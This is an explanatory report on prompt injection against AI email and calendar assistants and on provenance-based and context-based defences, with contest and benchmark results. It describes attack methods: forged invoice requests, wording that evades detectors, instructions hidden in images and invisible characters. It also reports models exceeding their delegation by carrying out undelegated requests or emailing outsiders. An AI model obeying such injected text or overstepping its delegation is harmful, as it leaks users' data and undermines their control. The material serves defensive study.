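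In the main phase, 3,018 of the participants' 370,724 submissions (0.8%) succeeded. About 24,000 submissions made the assistant send exactly the email the attacker wanted. Detectors flagged some 21,000 of these, stopping roughly 88% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The rate was probably higher on levels that used detectors, because the total includes levels where the defence only marked outside text as data.

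Persistence still helped teams get past the detectors. Teams that eventually beat Prompt Shield needed an average of 89 submissions before their first success, compared with 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the language-model judge. On the level where the attacker also had to extract a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried beat Prompt Shield when it was the only defence, but only 17% beat all the defences combined. A real attacker who sent hundreds of emails to one office manager would probably attract attention, but could practise on a copy of the assistant first.

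In the contest, the assistant called its email tool in about 19% of the cases where a detector flagged the message, but in only 4% of those where no detector did. The most persuasive wording was apparently also the easiest to detect. Some teams got round this by including invented conversations about the email and reports of progress on the user's task. GPT-4o-mini required attacks that seemed to stay on the task, while the other model, Phi-3, often followed direct instructions.

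In a comparison NIST published in 2025, new attacks that testers developed against one particular agent succeeded in 81% of cases, while the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11%. A test that uses only old attacks can therefore greatly understate an agent's vulnerability. The comparison does not show what an attacker gains by researching a person, because the testers studied the agent's weaknesses and not its user's life. Gray Swan's participants likewise adapted their attacks to the agent and its current task.

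Adapting to a user means finding out which supplier she pays, whom she trusts or what she is about to ask. LLMail-Inject came closest to this on the two levels where the assistant searched the mailbox for a topic, such as the second-quarter budget. Participants had to write an email that fit the user's question so that the search would return it. But the organisers told them the topic, and the same email would have worked on anyone who asked about it.

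The difference affects how well defenders can learn from past attacks. For the second phase of the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues blocked known attacks and paraphrases of them, and updated several defences. The success rate fell to 0.3%, although other changes to the levels may also have contributed. A blocklist works well against attackers who adapt to a defence or an agent, because they can reuse a successful text on many people and defenders will see it again. An email built around the office manager's invoices may appear only once, and the next victim's email would have different names, numbers and reasons.

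## Defences that track where information came from

Defences based on provenance, a record of where information came from and who could have altered it, limit what a stranger's message can make an assistant do. They don't have to recognise an attack's wording, so they also apply to an email written for one person and sent only once, which a blocklist cannot stop.

### What email authentication establishes

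Mail servers partly check where an email came from before an assistant reads it. They use three standards that rely on records published by the owner of the domain (the part of an address after the @ sign).

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send mail for the domain, and the receiving server checks that the sending server is on the list. But SPF applies to a return address that most mail programs don't display, so an attacker can pass the check with a domain of their own and show a different address in the "From" line.

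DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature to an email, and the receiving server checks it using a key that the signing domain has published. A valid signature shows that the domain's mail system signed the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts. The signing domain doesn't have to match the domain in the "From" line.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes this gap. A message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. The domain's owner can ask other servers to quarantine or reject messages that fail. If the office manager's firm has a strict policy, an outsider can't easily send her a message from the finance director's exact address.

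A pass shows which domain the message came from, but not whether the person who wrote it is honest. An attacker who registers a lookalike domain can set it up to pass all three checks. Mail that an intruder sends from the director's account also passes, because the firm's own server sends and signs it. If a supposed auditor quotes a forged approval, the DKIM signature confirms only that the message, including the forgery, has not changed since the auditor's domain sent it. A failure is also weak evidence, because forwarding can break SPF and a mailing list that adds a footer can break DKIM.

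An assistant can still use the checks to decide which data to trust. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) note that mail servers with a DMARC policy can authenticate senders' addresses. Software could then trust the sender's address on an email but not the body.

### Labels that follow the data

In information-flow control, software outside the model limits where data from a given source may go and what it may influence. The software labels each item by its source, carries the label to anything the model derives from that item, and checks the labels before a sensitive action.

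Costa and colleagues use two labels. Integrity is T for trusted data and U for untrusted data. Confidentiality is the set of people who may read the item, which for an email could be its sender and recipients. When the model combines two items, the result is trusted only if both items were, and only people who could read both may read it:

T ⊔ U = U

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The symbol ⊔ stands for combining labels. It is hard to tell which parts of the context influenced a model's output, so the software normally gives the output the combined label of the whole context. After one untrusted email enters the context, the software therefore labels everything the model writes as untrusted.

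The software can apply two rules before a tool call. The trusted-action rule allows a consequential call only if no untrusted data influenced it. The permitted-flow rule allows data to leave only if every recipient is already allowed to read it. The permitted-flow rule alone would not stop an injection from making the assistant send an email, but it limits who can receive the firm's data.

### The invoice request, label by label

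Suppose the office manager asks for her morning summary, and the new mail includes the false message about damaged invoice copies. The assistant reads the message, searches the firm's accounting system for the invoices, and proposes to email them to the outside address. The labels would change as follows.

| Item | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Her request for a summary | Trusted | Anyone |
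| The message about damaged copies | Untrusted | Office manager and the message's sender |
| The invoices in the accounting system | Trusted | Office manager and finance director |
| The model's context after reading all three | Untrusted | Office manager |
| The proposed email to the outside address | Untrusted | Office manager |

The proposed email breaks both rules. An untrusted message influenced the decision to send it, and the outside address is not among the permitted readers. The software blocks the call even though the model treated the story as true.

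The result is the same for the generic, account-bound and identity-bound versions of the attack. A genuine invoice number or the director's name may change how the model interprets a message, but it doesn't change the labels. Making the attack conditional doesn't help the attacker either, because the rules apply when the assistant tries to act, after the condition has been met.

### Planning before reading

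The same rules would also block harmless requests. If the office manager asked the assistant to summarise the overnight mail and send the summary to her boss, the assistant would have read untrusted text before it sent the summary. To avoid this, the model that chooses the assistant's actions can choose them before it receives the outside text.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several designs of this kind for an email and calendar assistant. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the assistant commits to a list of tool calls as soon as it receives the user's request. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to her boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry could change the text of the email but not add another call. An injection can still influence details the plan leaves open. If the user is replying to the attacker, for example,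 hidden text could make the assistant look up additional sensitive information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters.

The dual LLM pattern gives the tools to a planning model that never reads untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text without access to tools, and the software stores its answers in variables that the planning model can pass on without seeing their contents. The attacker can still influence those contents. For example, a draft reply could include instructions to the user's coworkers, or a further injection aimed at their assistants.

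Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect these patterns to make an email assistant only slightly less useful in most cases, because outsiders' text should rarely determine which actions it takes. But some requests, such as the holiday notice to regular collaborators, need a flexible plan because the assistant doesn't know the recipients in advance.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which extends the dual LLM pattern. The planning model writes a short program from the user's request, and an interpreter runs it, calling tools and the quarantined model as needed. The interpreter also labels the values and checks them against security policies.

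*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally describes what this achieves. An injection can only make one of the quarantined model's answers wrong, not add a tool call to a program that already exists. The program then uses the wrong answer. In one example, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply that the program sends. Labels, which the plain dual LLM pattern lacks, can expose this leak because an answer counts as private if any of its inputs was private.

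CaMeL and similar defences protect well against prompt injection, but assistants using them complete fewer tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences, tested CaMeL and a related system, DRIFT, on several models. Attacks on the AgentDojo tasks succeeded at most 6.4% of the time against either system, compared with up to 50.4% against an undefended assistant running Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that such defences reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Chang and colleagues found the same trade-off in their rewriting experiment.

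### FIDES and its cost

Costa and colleagues built a more flexible system, FIDES. It hides a value in a variable only when showing the value would make the context less trusted or more confidential. The planning model can read a hidden value, but its context then takes on that value's label, so the rules may block later actions.

FIDES can handle the office manager's request to summarise her mail and send the summary to her boss. It stores the emails in a variable, has the quarantined model summarise them into a second variable, and sends the contents of the second variable. The decision to send came only from her request, so a policy can allow the tool call even though the summary is untrusted.

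Some tasks depend on what an email says. If she asks the assistant to create an event for any meeting request, the planning model has to know whether the email contains one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and a policy may allow that answer because one bit is too little to carry an instruction. This feature is part of the design, but Costa and colleagues tested a version without it.

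In tests on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary assistant. FIDES without policy checks reduced this to 21, about the same as a simpler defence that removes unneeded tools at the start (20). With policy checks, FIDES stopped all of them.

AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successful attacks, which Costa and colleagues removed after inspecting them. The cases they removed across the systems they tested included actions the policy allowed and attacks that only changed text. The zero therefore means that no attack violated the policy, though some answers may still have been wrong.

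The table shows the share of tasks each assistant completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Environment | Ordinary assistant, no checks | Ordinary assistant with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Simple average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

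Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner with the same policy checks. Compared with an assistant that has no checks, FIDES completed about 34 percentage points fewer. The loss was smaller with a better model. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with the weaker model, because o1 used the variables more competently. Both models are now old, so a current one would probably reduce the loss further.

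### Passing on only numbers and fixed choices

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends the yes-or-no idea. Its quarantined model may pass the planning model whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the developer has approved. It may not pass free text, so an injected sentence cannot reach the planning model.

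Their calendar experiment used 100 pairs of simulated people, each with 10 to 30 events in a week of one-hour slots. One person's assistant had to arrange a meeting with the other by email. In the attack, the other person's first reply claimed to come from a trusted person and asked for the week's calendar data, including all event descriptions. An ordinary assistant running on GPT-4o leaked private event details in 63% of the email threads.

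In the defended version, the quarantined model converted each reply into a list of suggested time slots. It put the meeting's description into a variable that the planning model could copy into the calendar but not read. The defended assistant didn't leak event details in any thread. Without an attack, it arranged 91% of the meetings, compared with 90% for the ordinary assistant.

The attack used one fixed text, but a tailored message should do no better at getting free text through, because any message becomes a list of time slots. The attacker can still propose a bad time, and the times the assistant offers can reveal something about when the user is free. The meeting description is also a risk because it ends up in the user's calendar, where another assistant may later read it as ordinary text if the description has lost its untrusted label.

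This defence is suited to arranging meetings because a list of times contains almost everything the assistant needs. It is not suited to fixing software from written bug reports, where it reduced attack success from 98.9% to zero but also reduced the share of bugs fixed from 68.3% to 45.0%.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply a similar restriction to invoices. An assistant sending this month's invoices to the accounting department could have a separate model check each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. Text in a malicious file could then cause that file to be sent, but not any other.

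### Labels for text that a tool extracts from an image

All of these defences fail if data can lose its label on the way to an action. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that hides an instruction inside the logo of an email signature. A text filter misses the instruction because it becomes text only when one of the assistant's tools decodes the image. One agent may then pass it to another as ordinary output.

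Their defence, decode-time provenance binding, labels data as untrusted as soon as a tool decodes it. The software that handles all tool calls signs the label with a secret key and records it in a ledger that the agents cannot edit. Before a sensitive call, the software uses the ledger to trace the data behind the call and blocks the call if any of that data was untrusted.

All 24 test payloads succeeded without a defence, and 15 of them (62.5%) got past a keyword scanner. The new defence stopped all 24, but so did a simple label tracker. The signature and ledger made a difference only in further tests, where a compromised agent forged a trusted label or presented a genuine one from unrelated data.

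The tests used one logo and a very small language model, although the blocking decision did not depend on the model. The defence also needs a complete list of decoding tools, and an attack through an unlisted tool succeeded. In the published algorithm, only the output of listed tools starts out untrusted, so ordinary source labels would also be needed to mark a plain-English email about the office manager's invoices as untrusted.

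### Checking a claim against the mail server

Labels restrict what a false claim can cause, but they don't establish whether the claim is true. Checking the mail server can often show whether a claim about a mailbox is true. Wu and colleagues compared this kind of check with other defences against their invented mailbox faults, with 480 trials per defence.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
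| None | 73.54% |
| Four general changes to the prompt or input | 71.25% to 72.92% |
| Two general detectors based on language models | 70.21% and 71.04% |
| A detector for claims about the mailbox | 69.58% |
| An instruction to distrust unverified claims about the mailbox | 60.63% |
| AlignmentCheck, which looks for departures from the user's goal | 37.50% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls to suit the task | 26.67% |
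| EmailStateGuard, which queries the mail server | 0% |

The general changes, such as warnings to the model and markers around outside text, barely helped because the model still had to judge from the message whether the fault was real. Most attacks still worked even with a direct instruction about mailbox claims. AlignmentCheck and Progent did much better by examining actions, but an action can seem relevant and permissible even when the reason for it is false.

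Wu and colleagues' own prototype, EmailStateGuard, first queries the mail server, through the user's authenticated connection, for the mailbox's availability, message counts, delivery notices and, where supported, storage limits. If the server's records contradict the email, the guard blocks the related action. If the fault reported in the email is real, the guard then checks whether the proposed tool, recipient and scope fit the user's request and are a reasonable response, since even a full mailbox does not justify sending its contents to a stranger.

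If each of the 120 different messages counts as one independent test, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.5% even though no attack succeeded. The comparison measures only attack success, so it doesn't show how many legitimate actions the guard would block.

The approach depends on an authoritative record. A mail server records storage and delivery, but those records cannot confirm that a supplier received damaged copies or that the finance director spoke to an auditor. Defending against an account-bound attack would therefore require checks against other systems, such as the firm's accounts, and some claims have no record anywhere.

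### When the label is wrong

Suppose an intruder has taken over the finance director's account and asks for copies of recent invoices. The message passes email authentication, and if the firm's assistant labels all internal mail as trusted, it will label the intruder's request as trusted too. Chang and colleagues argue that a trusted label should never authorise every instruction in an item, and that the user's request should still limit what the assistant does. The office manager asked the assistant only for a summary, so a well-designed assistant would send nothing.

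The firm could instead label every email body as untrusted. The intruder's message would then fail the trusted-action rule, but it might still satisfy the permitted-flow rule. In the policies that Kolluri and colleagues use, a tool that sends data needs to satisfy only one of these rules. The director may read the invoices, so the assistant could be free to send them to his address, where the intruder could read them. Permitted-flow rules protect against recipients who lack permission, but here the intruder is using the director's permission.

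A trusted document can also contain hostile text. The office manager might keep an internal file of notes on suppliers and paste in part of an email that includes an injection. Software that labels files by their owner would treat the pasted passage as hers. Costa and colleagues describe a more informative integrity label, which lists everyone who could have contributed to an item. For combined items, the lists merge:

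{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

Under this scheme, the file's label would include the supplier only if the software detected the copying. An assistant can keep the label when it copies text, but the label is usually lost when a person copies and pastes. A note in an assistant's memory can lose its source in the same way.

Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration of this problem with a Skill, a set of instructions that users can install for Anthropic's Claude. A researcher added instructions in invisible characters to a legitimate Skill about security practices. The user had chosen to install the Skill, so its contents, including a hidden order to run the attacker's command, reached Claude as trusted material.

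### When the label is right and the content is false

A task may depend on information in an untrusted message. If the office manager asks her assistant to pay a new supplier's invoice, the account number may appear only in the supplier's email. A rule that the number must come from a trusted source would block the payment, but a rule that accepts untrusted sources would let an attacker supply the number. Similarly, FIDES failed many of AgentDojo's banking tasks because those tasks required the assistant to follow instructions in an untrusted file.

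Restricting the type of data does not solve this. In Jacob and colleagues' design, the quarantined model may pass on whole numbers, including account numbers. Their defence is not meant to stop misinformation. The assistant could compare the account number with those on the firm's earlier payments to the supplier, but a new supplier has none, and existing suppliers sometimes change banks.

A false summary can do harm even if the assistant takes no forbidden action. In an example from Chang and colleagues, an invoice for $500 contains an instruction to report the total as $50. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. Their rules could require that everything in a summary come from trusted sources, but the assistant could then summarise almost no outside email. The defence from Yocam and colleagues also protects only actions. These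 systems might not stop the injection Barracuda found about a supplier's payment details, which needed only a misleading summary to work.

Provenance can still help her judge a summary. The assistant could summarise each message separately, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest for files, and ordinary software could add the sender's address to each summary. Then one message could not alter another's summary, and an injection that misled the model could not change the address. If the request to change payment details appeared beside an address the firm had never dealt with, she would have a reason to call the supplier.

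### Genuine approvals that the rules block

People in offices often approve things by email. Suppose an office manager tells her AI assistant to send the auditor the invoices once the finance director agrees, and the director replies with his approval. A strict trusted-action rule treats his reply as untrusted text that cannot trigger anything, so the assistant cannot send the invoices as she asked. Critics of strict separation can fairly say that it stops some attacks by blocking useful work.

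FIDES could reduce the director's reply to a yes or no and let the policy accept it. But a forged reply would also produce a yes, and here that answer alone determines the decision. The policy would also have to require an authenticated address, but an intruder using the director's account would meet that requirement. Telling a genuine approval from an identical forgery again requires a check outside the message.

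Kolluri and colleagues, who include several FIDES designers, reply that the usual comparison is unfair because an ordinary assistant completes more tasks only when it is unrestricted, and real products often ask the user to approve every consequential action. When the researchers counted only tasks that needed no approval, an ordinary assistant on o3-mini completed 24.3% and FIDES completed 50.1%. A new version, Prudentia, completed 59.1%. It has the rules in advance, so it can plan to avoid breaking them.

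When a rule would block an action, these systems ask the user to approve it. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data once, after which the software treats it as trusted. If a colleague emails the user a list of ten tasks, they can endorse the email instead of approving ten separate actions. On o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals or endorsements across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with about 37 for FIDES. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%.

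These figures come from runs without attacks, and the researchers assumed that users would approve legitimate requests and reject malicious ones. Personalisation could matter again when users make that decision. The software ignores a correct invoice number when it assigns labels, but the office manager may endorse an email because the number is correct. The assistant could then follow any instruction in that email without asking her again. If she had to approve each action separately, she would at least have a chance to notice the outside address.

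Kolluri and colleagues did not extend endorsement to confidentiality. Prudentia cannot prompt the user to declare a private document generally safe to share, because whether sharing it is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. If sending the document would break the rules, the user must approve that particular message.

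## Defences that use what is normal for the user

Whether an assistant should share an invoice depends partly on facts that a source label doesn't record, such as who audits the firm and what the office manager normally sends the auditor. Some of these facts are in the manager's contacts, her sent mail and the request she has just made. A defence can compare each proposed action with these facts, which are the same kind of personal detail that makes a tailored attack convincing.

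### Contextual integrity and the invoice request

Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its context. For example, a patient expects her doctor to send her test results to a specialist, but not to her employer. The theory describes each flow by five parameters: sender, receiver, subject, information type and transmission principle (the conditions under which the information may pass). Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same parameters to any action that an assistant takes because of something it has read.

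The table compares the false message from the finance director with a genuine instruction to send the same invoices to the firm's auditor.

| Parameter | What it covers | False message | Genuine instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request | An outsider using the director's name | The office manager |
| Receiver | Who gets the result | An unfamiliar outside address | The address in the auditor's contract |
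| Subject | Whose data or interests are involved | The firm and its suppliers | The firm and its suppliers |
| Information type | What the assistant would disclose or do | Invoices with prices and bank details | The same invoices |
| Transmission principle | The authority for the action | An agreement that only the message mentions | Her instruction to the assistant |

The subject and information type are the same in both cases, so a general rule about invoices couldn't distinguish them. The attacker's message includes a claim about each of the other three, but the assistant should not rely on any of these claims. The assistant can take the receiver from the auditor's contract and the authority from the office manager's own request.

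A user's habits are weaker evidence of what she wants than her request is. If she has sent her auditor invoices every quarter for three years, another batch to the same address would be normal, but the assistant still shouldn't send it when she has asked only for a summary. It is therefore safer for the assistant to use her habits only to hold back unusual actions, and never as grounds for authorising one.

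### What a history of requests adds

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether past requests help a model recognise the limits of what a user has delegated to it. In each of 300 scenarios, the user let the assistant handle one kind of request from a particular person, without saying what this excluded. That person later asked for something the user had not delegated. For instance, the office manager might let her assistant accept a colleague's meeting requests, and the colleague might then ask it for a supplier's contract. In 129 scenarios, the extra request was more serious, such as to delete data, impersonate someone or send private information out.

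In some runs, the extra request came straight after the delegation, and in others it came after one to ten legitimate requests. The table shows how often each model carried out the request it should have declined.

| Model | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The models still carried out 93.0% to 94.0% of legitimate requests with a history, compared with 91.6% to 95.0% without one, so they had not simply become reluctant to act. But two of the three models still went beyond their delegation in about a quarter of the scenarios, so a history, though useful as a guide, is a poor substitute for a rule.

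### An explicit limit on outside communication

Another of their experiments combined two requests in one email thread. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague forwarded a message from an outside contact and asked the assistant to complete an internal task, such as creating a ticket, and to reply to the outside contact. The user had authorised the internal task but not the reply.

GPT-5.2 wrote to the outside contact in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside communication needed her approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%. Zero in 100 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

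Neither experiment tests a full defence against an adaptive attacker. Nobody disguised a request or revised it after a refusal, and the limit was only an instruction to the model, which an attacker might try to undo. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests of forged approvals, one tactic was to invent a message from the user dated after an earlier restriction. Software that checks the recipient's domain before sending would enforce the same limit, and an invented message could not lift it.

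### Policies written for one task

Users cannot be expected to state every limit with every request. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes that a language model write new rules for each request. This model receives the request, descriptions of the tools and some context that the developer trusts, such as contacts and file names, but not the contents of emails. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against the rules.

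In their example, a user called Alice asks the assistant to get her unread work emails and answer any urgent ones. The resulting policy allows the assistant to send email only from Alice, to addresses at her company, with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids deletion. Each rule comes with a written reason so a person can check it. For the office manager's morning summary, a sensible policy would permit reading and searching but not sending. An attacker who knew all about the manager's invoices could not change that policy, because the model that writes it never reads the attacker's message.

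Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype on 20 invented tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. It completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with task-specific policies, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none with a fixed read-only policy.

They also planted an email asking for messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded. The task-specific policies blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had told the assistant to do what urgent emails asked. A test with one planted email is weak evidence of security, but it illustrates how the same text can be acceptable under one user request and not under another.

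In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write policies that also depend on what the assistant has already done and found. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the assistant must first read the list of invoices, and may then pay only Acme, and only an amount from that list. This prevents a payment to another company, but the assistant might still pay a false Acme invoice if one is in the list.

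Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker fully controlled the assistant. They counted an attack as blocked only if no sequence of tool calls allowed by the policy could achieve the attack's goal. The table compares their policies with a simpler defence, a list of permitted tools for each task.

| Benchmark | Attacks | Blocked by a list of tools | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7% to 86.8% | 93.2% to 95.2% |
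| Toolathlon, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The Toolathlon attacks used the same tools and data as the user's own task, so they are a better guide to injections that fit what the user is doing. Even the more detailed policies left about a third of these attacks possible. Most of those depended on the content of something the assistant wrote, such as the body of an email, which fixed rules cannot easily judge. Sapien can ask a model to check such content, but the researchers assumed that an attacker would always fool this check, so the policies might do better in practice.

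With the policies in place, the assistant completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, depending on the model. The delay is a bigger drawback, because writing a policy took an average of 43 to 100 seconds per task, which is a long wait for a morning summary. Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing policies for similar requests, which would suit someone who asks for the same thing every day.

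A vague request leads to a loose policy. If the office manager says "handle my inbox", almost any email action might be what she wants. If she says "reply to Bob" and has messages from two people called Bob, the policy may permit a reply to either, even if one is an attacker. In *AutoDojo*'s tests of an undefended assistant running Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks on banking tasks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the request left the choice of action open, but in 13.9% when it specified everything. These figures support OpenAI's advice against broad instructions. An assistant can also ask which Bob she means before it writes the policy.

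### Known senders and uninvited events

Some rules about what is normal for a user don't need a language model. Google Calendar has a setting that adds events automatically only when they come from a known sender. According to Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022), a known sender is someone at the same company domain, in the user's contacts or with whom she has interacted before. Other invitations still arrive by email, but enter the calendar only after she accepts them. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* also lists an option to add invitations only once she has responded to them by email.

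Either setting would probably have kept a stranger's payload out of the calendar in the Gemini attacks by Nassi and colleagues and by Miggo. Google fixed the flaw Miggo found, but Captain (2026) argued in *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk* that the larger risk remained because apps automatically trust incoming information. Brown University switched everyone to the known-sender setting because unauthorised invitations were bypassing its security and anti-phishing services. Individuals can switch the setting off if it disrupts their work.

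The setting doesn't protect an assistant that also reads email, since the invitation is still in the inbox. A developer could apply a similar rule to email by leaving messages from unknown senders out of the assistant's searches, or by letting it report those messages but not act on them. The office manager would then have to deal with new customers herself.

Known-sender rules also work best against the attackers who know least about the user. A stranger who has only her email address fails the test, but someone who has broken into her supplier's mailbox passes it, because the break-in provides both the personal details and a trusted address.

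### First-time recipients and payees

An attacker who gets past a rule about senders usually still needs the assistant to send something. Software can check whether the user has ever written to the recipient's address and hold the message if she hasn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied a similar limit in the tests by Wei and colleagues, but a software rule would not depend on the model.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) applied this idea to payments with a list of known payees. The list excluded an attacker's account made to resemble a real one. The paper tested two current models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 pairs of user task and injection per condition. The models resisted every attack without a defence, so the list could not lower the success rate. It did block seven attacker-directed tool calls, and would have blocked them however persuasive the message was.

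A familiar address can still be unsafe. An intruder in the supplier's mailbox might ask for copies of the firm's recent invoices, using an address the office manager has written to many times. But the supplier normally receives correspondence about its own invoices, not other companies' prices and bank details. The rule has to check the receiver and the information type together, which is why contextual integrity treats them as parts of one flow.

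Combining conditions also reduces interruptions. In an invented example, the assistant sends 40 emails a day for her, two of them to new addresses, and one email to a new address every two weeks includes financial records. Asking her about every email would produce 40 prompts a day, and asking only about new addresses would produce two. Asking only when a new address would receive financial records would produce about two a month, few enough for her to read carefully. This narrower rule would miss the intruder in the supplier's mailbox, so the firm would also need the separate check on whose invoices are being sent.

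### When the assistant asks for approval

Of the 63 email assistants that Wu and colleagues surveyed, 57 (90.48%) acted without asking the user for confirmation. Confirmation would prevent some attacks, but it can't stop an assistant from showing the user a false summary, because displaying text requires no approval.

People who get many permission prompts tend to approve them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming assistant approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

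An office manager may judge an email better than a tester judges a command, and she has more to lose than someone in a test environment. But similar behaviour appears outside that experiment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command without explaining its effect.

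*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background as they supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, a calendar and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. In another group, a model handled the routine actions and people decided the rest, and 53.9% of the overreaching actions were blocked.

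A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions when the assistant asked. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since most people in every group were happy for the assistant to call the airport about a flight. The study involved no attacker. Yan also recruited some of the third group later than the others, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the finding that people rarely commit to a firm rule.

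The content of an approval prompt also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the office manager's. A user lets an agent send only summary totals to an outside auditor. An injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look correct, so a prompt that shows only those two details gives the user no reason to object.

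Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 people to four kinds of prompt. Each person judged six harmful and six legitimate requests.

| Information in the prompt | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
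| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the invoice file, the last version stated that the agent had built the attachment from full invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the effect could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Half the requests were harmful, which may have kept participants more alert than they would be with a real mailbox, where harmful requests are rare. Even with the best prompt, participants still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

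Hossain and colleagues take the details in the approval prompt from a trusted record of the agent's tool calls rather than from the agent's own description of the action, which could be wrong if an injection has misled the agent. The approval applies only to the exact file and recipient shown, so the agent can't change them afterwards.

### Automated review in current products

Developers are replacing some permission prompts with automated checks. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A classifier allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way to do the task. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands they saw.

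Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded, so the test is weak evidence of how much the classifier helped. Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent for its programming tool Codex, made a clearer difference, reducing the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. The scenarios were new to all the models, but the attacks were not written for individual users.

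Google and Microsoft have narrower checks, such as Gemini's confirmation prompts and Copilot's check on memory changes. All these controls are based on the current action or task, and their published descriptions don't mention comparing it with what the individual user normally does.

### Confirming through a separate channel

For a few actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details, the office manager needs confirmation from someone else. She should ask for it through a channel that the sender doesn't control. If the request came from the finance director's email account, she should phone him, but not on a number given in the message, because the attacker could have supplied it.

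The call takes several minutes and depends on the director being available, so a firm would reserve it for actions that are hard to reverse. The assistant can help by preparing the change, holding it until the call is made, and showing the user the director's number from the company directory.

### New users and unusual requests

A defence based on past behaviour has little history to draw on when somebody has just opened an account or started a new job. The models in the history experiment exceeded their delegation most often in this situation. But an explicit limit works from the first day, and an employer can supply a company directory and a list of approved suppliers. The assistant could also start with read-only access until the user grants more permissions.

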